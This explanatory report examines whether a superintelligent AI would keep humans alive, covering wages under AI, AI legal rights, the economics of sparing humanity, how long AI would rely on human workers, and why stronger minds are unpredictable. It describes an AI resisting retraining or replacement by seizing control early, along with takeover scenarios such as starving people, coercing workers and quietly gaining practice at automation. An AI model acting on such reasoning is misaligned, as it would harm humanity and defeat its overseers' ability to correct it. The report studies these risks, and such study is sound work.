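Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than humans at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs. Suppose an AI could use one unit of computing power to do a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could produce only $200 of value in the same hour. If the AI could instead use that unit to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, it should do the engineering and leave the appointment to the human. Smith argues that more computing power would not change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

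That answers people who think AI labor will become so cheap that nobody will bother to ration it. It doesn't settle whether trade would cover the cost of keeping people alive, which depends on how valuable computing power is compared with the food and energy they need. A boom in AI could raise the value of energy as fast as the value of computing power.

Smith sees this danger. Humans don't use computing power, but they do use energy, so if adding energy were enough to produce more computing power, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He argues that energy isn't enough, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so something else must be making chips expensive. This is reasonable evidence about chipmaking as people do it, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would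 have every reason to work on those bottlenecks and would be better at it than today's engineers.

In the 2026 clarifications, Smith says many readers thought he was promising good jobs, when he had argued only that they were possible. The jobs depend on limits that apply to AI and not to humans. He names scarce computing power and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers may use. He now presents the post as a case for laws that impose such restrictions. These could protect people from the owners of AI, but not from an AI that was able to ignore the laws. Smith had assumed that humans would own the AI, and he lists among his worries that it might come to own itself.

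### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computing power grew without limit. He assumes that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. Some work is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price soars. Possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is *supplementary*, meaning that growth can continue without more of it.

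In the long run AI takes on every bottleneck, even though Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might suggest that it would leave some to humans. The supply of human work is fixed while computing power keeps growing, so any bottleneck that relied on humans alone would hold back everything else. People can still work alongside AI on bottlenecks, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

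Their pay depends on how much computing power they save. If replacing an hour of someone's work would take α units of computing power, and each unit adds *A* to the economy's output, the hourly wage is

$$W = A\alpha.$$

If replacing someone's work took 50 units an hour, and each unit added $2 to the economy, that person would earn $100 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than their own *A*α, because otherwise their work would be worth automating.

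Wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second each, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. Labor's share of income would shrink toward zero along with the brains' share of computation.

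Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is large enough to produce both goods, its own costs set the price. In the hamburger example, the AI gives up four hamburgers to make a video, so the human could charge close to four hamburgers for a video. That is the best price the human could hope for, but it leaves the AI with almost nothing to gain from the trade and almost nothing to lose by ending it. This matters for people's safety because a good wage in a competitive market doesn't show that the employer would lose much without the worker.

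Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must be paying them at least that much to stay. He adds that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. People need land and energy to live, so this exception applies to the cost of keeping them alive. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, people own the land and energy and would collect the higher returns. They would collect them only for as long as the AI respected their ownership.

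In *Discussion*, a commentary on the model, Neil Thompson (not Henry), Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) stress the point about scarce resources, with rare earth minerals as an example. They also think workers could lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation, even if they gain compared with a world that had none. But they expect the change to be slow. One study they cite found that, for tasks computer vision systems could already do, humans would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

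People can also have jobs that don't pay enough to live on. In a simulation described in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI firms entered an economy with fourteen human workers. All fourteen kept their jobs, but specialists' wages fell from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a 33 percent chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 percent chance that they will within a century. These probabilities are guesses, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't rule out wages that low, because it doesn't guarantee any minimum wage.

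### Legal rights for AIs

If trade protects people only where property is secure, one response is to make property secure for both humans and AIs. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict because it lets companies switch off or retrain any AI whose goals they dislike. Such an AI therefore has reason to attack first, and people have reason to attack before it does.

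In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then earn computing power by, say, inventing a vaccine, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

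The numbers are only illustrative, but the result is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a small fixed percentage less than the one before, their total value has a limit. With a payoff of 3, that limit is above 5,000 only if the discount is less than 0.06 percent per exchange. The model also treats the 5,000 as a one-time prize, although an AI that had seized the world's factories could keep using them.

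Trade also doesn't remove the risk of mutual attack. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which peace is stable only if the AI expects to do worse by seizing control than by cooperating. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome.

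Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But the parties in those studies needed each other's people. A conqueror who killed a city's merchants would lose most of the city's value, while an AI with better substitutes for humans would not.

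They accept that their scheme fails if human labor becomes worthless to AIs, and here their argument overlaps with Smith's. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may prefer to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, because doing the maintenance itself would take computing time away from finding primes. This could remain true however clever the AI became. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

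A related proposal, *Against Coercion* (2026), would give AIs legal ownership of the computing resources they run on and of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Even superintelligences would keep to this contract and respect property, partly because the contract would protect them from one another. That is plausible if there are several evenly matched superintelligences. But they could respect one another's property and still exclude people from the contract, as European powers often did when they signed treaties among themselves about land where other people lived.

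### Destroyed or ignored

A superintelligence might leave people alone even if they had nothing it wanted to buy. Humans have no use for most beetles and seldom go out of their way to kill them. In the inequality from the start, *b* is then zero, and people survive if the AI would lose more by removing them than it could gain from the resources they live on.

Henry Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but this is hard to imagine because a payment has to be something the AI wants.

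Some optimists argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would not bother with Earth. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 by comparing Earth's sunlight to a billionaire's money. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate then worth about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he does not send that sum to strangers. A stranger also could not expect to sell him a cookie for $77, however much Arnault wanted one, if he could buy it for less elsewhere.

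The comparison with Arnault does rebut the claim that a rich AI would share, since wealth alone is no reason to give. But it assumes that the AI already owns all the sunlight. Arnault doesn't rob strangers of $77, partly because robbery would be more trouble than it was worth. People already have their sunlight, but the trouble of taking it wouldn't protect them in the same way, because the AI's solar collectors would cut off Earth's light without anyone attacking it. The AI would have to go out of its way to spare people.

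Yudkowsky gives two reasons why an AI would want all the sunlight. He expects an AI produced by present methods to have many goals, and thinks at least one of them would probably always benefit from a little more energy. He also argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. The second argument is partly persuasive, but an AI could want to do hard tasks well without wanting the entire output of a star.

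Soares gives further reasons why a truly indifferent AI would kill people. It could burn living things for fuel. By his recollection, the plants and animals on a square meter of land hold about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls there. This one-time gain would matter only to an AI in a great hurry, but Soares thinks it might be in one, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying distant galaxies out of its reach. He also argues that an AI able to rearrange matter freely could turn people into better trading partners, or into machines that would work without payment.

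His other reason is that people might build a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than policing them forever. But an AI that controlled the world's chip factories could prevent a rival without killing anyone, by denying people advanced computers. Soares agrees that humanity would still be alive if it were confined to the solar system and held at a low level of technology, though he considers that outcome unlikely.

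The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from how few resources it would take to keep people alive. If sparing them takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that cared about them even that much would spare them. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. Soares answers that he was explaining only what a completely indifferent AI would do. So they disagree mainly about whether an AI would be completely indifferent, rather than about what such an AI would do.

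Keeping people alive could take even less energy than letting sunlight reach Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent. An AI with a faint concern for people might therefore keep them in a small enclosure and use the rest of the planet. It might also, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, care about them in a way that did them no good.

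Yudkowsky also objects to relying on an AI's slight concern for humans. If Arnault gave away his money $77 at a time, he would run out before making three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things to spend $77 on. But an AI trained on human writing would not be choosing humans at random from all the things it could spend resources on.

These fractions apply to an AI that can already use the resources of the whole solar system. An AI still confined to Earth would have to give up a far larger share of its resources to spare people, because they occupy much of the best land and use most of the electricity. An AI willing to give up only one billionth of its resources for people would not give up that much. At that stage, people would be safer if the AI still needed them to keep its machines running.

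## How long AI systems would depend on human workers

Today's AI systems need people. They run in data centers that draw power from electricity grids, and people operate the power plants, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. In the inequality at the start of this report, *b* is currently very large, because an AI that removed everyone would lose everything it runs on. This dependence is the strongest factual objection to the claim that a superintelligence would have no use for humans.

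In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful machine mind looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that in anything like today's economy the AI would lose too, because it would have killed the people who keep the power grid running and who make and fit its spare parts. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that AI runs on last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few firms, and the steps are spread around the world. Much of what the engineers know is unwritten and learned on the job from other engineers, and rival organizations have found it hard to copy.

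Without human workers, electricity would probably fail long before the chips wore out, so an AI that could keep some power plants running would have several years to learn how to make chips. One commenter objects that the AI Impacts essay overlooks partial solutions like this because it never seriously tries to work out how an AI would solve the problem. The criticism is fair, but a partial solution only gives the AI more time, and it would still have to learn to make chips.

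AI Impacts argues that even if a superintelligence worked out how to do all of this, it could not be confident without practice, and would be risking its future on untested skills. If it did practice, people would probably notice, because making semiconductors is much harder to hide than a bad intention. But this assumes that the practice would look suspicious. Companies want to automate chip factories and power plants anyway and would pay for the trials, so an AI could get most of the practice it needed by doing what its owners asked.

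The objection also applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI with a task it could finish in a week would lose nothing if the power failed afterwards. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that such an AI would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

### What a self-sustaining AI would need

*Self-sustaining AI* means AI systems and machines that can run, repair and reproduce their own physical base without human labor. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, proposed a very similar milestone. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

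Even to stay switched on without human workers, AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could at first run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. Robots would also have to build and repair other robots. Over longer periods, the AI systems would need to replace materials that ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

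If human workers still maintained the power plants by hand, even an AI that knew how to do all this might have too few robots to take over when those workers died. Cotra doubts that this shortage would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace the last few human workers. The AI might not be sure either, which would give it a reason to keep those workers until it found out.

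### Robots in 2026

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), and installed more than 600,000 that year. Most of the recent excitement is about humanoid robots, which are much less common but could in principle use the same tools and work in the same places as people.

Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to an estimate by the market-research firm IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). About 70 percent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centers. *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of just over 22,000, with 13 percent going to manufacturing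 and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. A later Counterpoint figure, reported by the news site HumanoidMegaHub, puts the year's total at more than 38,000 by the end of September.

The humanoid robots already in use do very narrow work. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. Sellers notes that each robot did one task in one controlled area. The consultancy Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids working in production in factories and supply chains through 2028.

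Keeping a power grid running is very different work, because repair crews go to unfamiliar places and find faults nobody expected. The closest published test took place in homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A version trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed 9 percent. Better training made a big difference, but a repair crew that failed nearly half the time could not keep a grid going for long.

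AI has advanced faster at work that doesn't need a body. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only work done on computers, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could do physical work such as replacing a burnt-out electrical transformer.

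Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and a good grasp of how objects move. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. So a machine with fairly crude hands can do skilled work if something competent controls it. But those machines had human crews to maintain them, and a self-sustaining AI would have no such crews.

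### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* contains two forecasts for self-sustaining AI that differ by about four decades. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written extensively about self-driving cars, thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

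Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when they are cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth using for most jobs. Lee's favorite example is Starship, a company whose wheeled lunch-delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

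They also disagree about how hard it would be to replace workers' know-how. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AIs on much of that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that future AIs may be much better than people at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment is a good guide to what would happen if people vanished today, but less so to a world in which AIs have worked in the factories for years.

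Lee's best argument is about the last 1 percent of each job. Specialized machines can already do most of the work in many tasks, but someone has to bring them parts or fix them when they jam. Those people are spread all over the world, because a mine in Chile needs workers on site. An economy could therefore become almost completely automated and still need many people.

The robot figures for 2026 partly support both Cotra and Lee. Production is growing about as fast as Cotra would hope, but most of the robots are not yet doing useful work. Both say they will watch how many humanoids companies make and how good the robots' hands become. Lee will also watch what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

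AI could shorten its dependence on human workers by speeding up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It expects slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Robotics would probably fall in between, since an AI can test a design in simulation but has to run a physical joint to learn how long it lasts. Cotra adds that a superintelligence might skip robots and use self-replicating technology closer to biology, which would make forecasts based on robot production irrelevant.

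### How fast a machine economy could grow

Once machines could make more machines, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one holds. Binder adds the robots and computers needed to replace human workers, assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, and calculates the fastest rate at which everything could grow together. With American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, output could double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to less than two years.

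The cost of robots would hardly prolong AI systems' dependence on human workers, because the robots would quickly pay for themselves. Paying a worker $30 an hour around the clock would cost about $263,000 a year, so a $30,000 robot that could do the same work would pay for itself in about six weeks.

Getting to that point would take longer. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Commenters on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first post in the series behind these estimates, suspect that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. Binder doubts this because chip production is a small share of the equipment the economy would need, but admits to not having studied the question in detail.

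Binder's most striking result comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, which asks how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself with better technology. The limit depends on the *energy payback time*, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day pays back its energy in ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels,

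$$\text{doubling time} \ge 0.69 \times \text{payback time}.$$

(The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels start helping to build others right away.)

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs one that needs to last only a year. Robots unroll panels of thin plastic film on the ground and staple them down, and batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometers long, this system generates the energy used to make it in 10.4 days, so it could double in about a week. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises that to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across four versions of the design, the shortest doubling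 time is between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain.

These figures are limits on how fast the energy supply could grow, and Binder doesn't predict that anyone will reach them. The design allows for decades of engineering progress. Its panels use a type of cell that no one yet makes on a large scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst used in its batteries for only hundreds of hours. It also assumes plenty of robot workers, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to multiply than solar panels. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) could name no other public analysis of this kind, so there is little to check Binder's against. Binder discussed the work in Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's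 analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder's most important assumption here is that the AI already has abundant robot labor. Such an AI would no longer depend on people in the way that today's systems do, so Binder's result gives almost no information about how long dependence would last. It does suggest that an AI could outgrow the human economy very quickly once that dependence ended.

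Binder also considers what would happen if machines could never do one task in 20. People could then all move from the other 19 tasks to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. Binder concludes that a few tasks machines can't do would hardly slow growth. But if even one of those tasks were essential, an AI that killed everyone would still destroy itself.

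### Some workers or all people

An AI that depends on human labor doesn't need all humans. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6 percent of the world's population. The number is larger if it includes the farmers and doctors who keep those workers alive, and an AI that needed workers for several decades would also need children to replace them. Even so, a small fraction of humanity might meet the AI's needs, and its dependence on them would give it no reason to spare everyone else.

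The number of human workers an AI needs could fall well before robots can do everything. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. The workers would need no expertise, so the AI could replace any of them with almost anyone else. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full automation, though he doubts that people would accept it. He also thinks it would still require tens of millions of workers. Cotra worries about when only a few thousand are needed, because an AI might then manage with only people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it.

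AI Impacts also considers coercion and persuasion, and argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small group. That is true if the workers have to be persuaded to help a hostile AI. But most people who maintain power plants today do it for the pay, without asking what the electricity is for. An AI with enough money could keep paying them, and they might never learn that anything had changed.

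Depending on human workers wouldn't prevent an AI from taking control. Cotra thinks AI systems might effectively take over the world and stay in charge while people still did important physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects too. Dependence does rule out killing everyone, and RAND, a policy research institute, likewise concludes that an AI could make humans extinct only if it could carry on without them. But dependence doesn't determine how the survivors would live.

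### Bargaining power and delay

Workers have bargaining power if they can stop working and the AI can't quickly replace them. A strike could reduce the AI's output only until it replaced them, which might take ten years if it had to develop a substitute, or six weeks if a factory could already supply robots. The strikers would also have to act together. If a thousand chip engineers were the only people able to run a factory, they could demand a great deal as a group, but any one of them could demand very little if the other 999 kept working.

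Higher pay would not protect people once the AI had a substitute for their work. A promise from the AI might not protect them either, because it would have less reason to keep its word once it no longer needed them. Binder describes a similar problem between states and citizens. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and this need has helped make governments accountable, but rulers who can live off oil revenue often ignore their people. Full automation, Binder warns, "could make every state a petrostate." The comparison is imperfect because even these rulers usually need some people to run the oil wells and guard the palace, while an AI with a self-sustaining base would need no one.

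People would do better to use their bargaining power to keep the AI dependent on them. They could agree not to automate some essential step, such as making a part that every robot needs. By Binder's arithmetic, this would do little to slow growth at first. The lost output would rise as the economy grew, though, and anyone who broke the agreement could become much richer. Binder argues that a ban in one country would move production to another, and that even if the United States and China both agreed to a ban, they would have to stop everyone else from automating the step. An AI could also look for a way to do the forbidden step itself.

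If nobody keeps such a step in human hands, dependence only delays the outcome, and an AI could wait. It would have good reason to be helpful in the meantime, since people would be building the machines that replaced them. But its developers might retrain it or replace it with a rival while it waited, so it might try to seize control early. It would then have to keep alive the people it still depended on. The delay helps people mainly if they use it to find out what the AI's goals are and change them.

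Once an AI could survive without people, they would be dispensable in the sense used earlier, but they might still do some jobs more cheaply than robots could. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well past barely self-sufficient AI, at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any goal that consists of changing the physical world, such as mining ore or generating energy. Between the two stages, an AI would benefit from keeping any workers whose work was worth more than their upkeep, but there would be fewer of them as robots built more robots and robot labor became cheaper.

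## Why a stronger mind's strategies cannot be predicted in detail

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, argues that they could not have known. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, and none of the programmers was that good at chess.

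The principle is named after the fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, another Arbital entry, Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." When a task is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. This is the main support for premise 4. If people can't work out a superintelligence's moves, their failure to find a winning plan for it is weak evidence that it has none.

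One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a patient person could find Deep Blue's move by working through its program on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculation. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point about an ant that has billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. Such an ant might work out what humans are doing, but no such ant exists, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

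A more practical way to predict a chess program's moves is to run a second copy of it, which works well. The Arbital entry claims only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". This method would be harder to use with an AI that acted in the world, because the copy would need to receive everything the original was going to see, including people's reactions to it.

### Predicting who wins

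A novice who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how, using a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same next move for either, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn next but still be sure of getting there.

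The visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, knows the city and plans well enough to get there, and that a road is open. So to predict that an agent will succeed, we need to know its goal, how its skill compares with the difficulty of the task or the skill of its opponents, and whether success is possible from where it starts.

Knowing how likely each move is would not be enough. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its own move by lottery using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move of both programs, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose one move in every position is a disaster, and the spectator, who can't tell which one it is, gives it a 5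 percent chance. Deep Blue sees the disaster and avoids it. RandomBlue walks into it one time in 20, so the chance that it does so at least once in 40 moves is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

A move by Deep Blue that nobody expected is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue, which chooses its moves at random, is probably a blunder.

The same is true of some systems without intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep the room near a set temperature, so the temperature is easier to predict than the switching.

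In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book that uses a different kind of prediction. Someone who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will end up. These forecasts work because nearly all the possible outcomes are of one kind, not because of anyone's skill. People know this from calculation or long experience. Nobody has that sort of knowledge about superintelligence, so the argument depends more on the chess comparison.

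### Whether the position can be won

Chess players have a good measure of relative skill in Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of past games. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected share of the points (counting a draw as half) is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}.$$

Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives Magnus Carlsen's record human rating as 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. On those figures Carlsen could expect less than 2 percent of the points. (The comparison is rough, since programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.)

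But the formula assumes that both sides start with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested what happens when they don't. titotal had a rating of about 1100 and, by the formula, roughly one chance in a million of beating the program Stockfish. titotal won about 90 percent of the games when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without two bishops, and about 2 percent when it started without a rook. When Stockfish gave up only a knight, titotal lost every game. So a huge advantage in skill can make up for a missing rook against this opponent, but not for a missing queen.

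Stockfish isn't designed to play with a handicap, because it chooses its moves as though the opponent will reply well. A version of another program, Leela, has trained to play with a handicap against opponents who make human mistakes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), this version played fast games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur says playing against it is like "playing chess while tired". The amateur kept blundering, and more often than not lost despite an overwhelming advantage.

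A side that starts a rook down should lose against perfect play. Leela usually wins even from that position because the best humans don't play perfectly, especially in a hurry. Whether a position is winnable depends on the opponent's weaknesses as well as on what each side has, and people easily underestimate their own weaknesses. This supports premise 4, but it doesn't show that humanity's position against a superintelligence is like starting a rook up rather than a queen up.

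### Rich domains

Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. A *rich domain* is an area of action too large or too poorly understood for people to search fully or to bound. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply limit them. Domains range from closed to rich roughly as follows:

| Domain | Can people search it fully? | Can people set firm limits? |
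|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on paper | Yes, since nine squares allow at most 19,683 arrangements | Yes, since either player can force a draw |
| Chess on the board | No, there are far too many positions | Partly, since the rules are complete and fixed |
| Computer networks | No | Only for small parts, since nobody knows every flaw in the software and hardware |
| Human psychology | No | Hardly, since nobody has a complete set of rules |
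| The physical world | No | Only through the laws of physics |

Networks come after chess because their written rules describe how machines should behave, and real machines don't always follow them. Gwern's example is encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often got at encrypted data by exploiting faulty software or tampering with equipment, without solving the mathematical problem that protected the data. Psychology comes later still because engineers can at least read a network's code. The physical world comes last because it contains all the others. In Arbital's *Real-world domain*, one solution to the problem of driving somewhere is to earn a salary and pay for a ride.

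The first two rows hold only on paper and on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that are not chess moves, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or switching pieces while nobody is looking. A chess program can't do any of these. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that the program is therefore uncontainable for a novice on the board, where the novice can't imagine everything it might do, but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

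Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts a domain as rich only if it is large and more computing power brings better results. Suppose someone has to guess a random 30-digit number and learns only whether each guess is right. There are more possibilities than anyone could try, and a wrong guess gives no hint about where to look next, so cleverness doesn't help and a superintelligence would gain only from guessing faster.

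*What is Vinge's principle?* argues that a domain must be rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. Chess, computer security and medicine all meet this condition. If people stop finding better strategies, the domain may still be rich, since they could be stuck rather than have found them all.

### The air conditioner

In ordinary cases of uncontainability, people fail to think of a plan but would see the point if someone showed it to them. In the strong form, they would not recognize the plan as a solution even then. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a scheme to run river water over the walls, but would not recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution. In an air conditioner, a compressor squeezes a gas, which heats up, sheds the heat outdoors and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then passes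 into a space at lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, the 11th-century reader has no more reason to expect cold air from this box than from any other.

If the drawing were detailed enough and the reader had the parts and a power supply, they could build the machine and feel the cold air. So the strong form is about what people can recognize before they try it. Finding out by trying is fine for an air conditioner, but much less so for a plan that might kill them.

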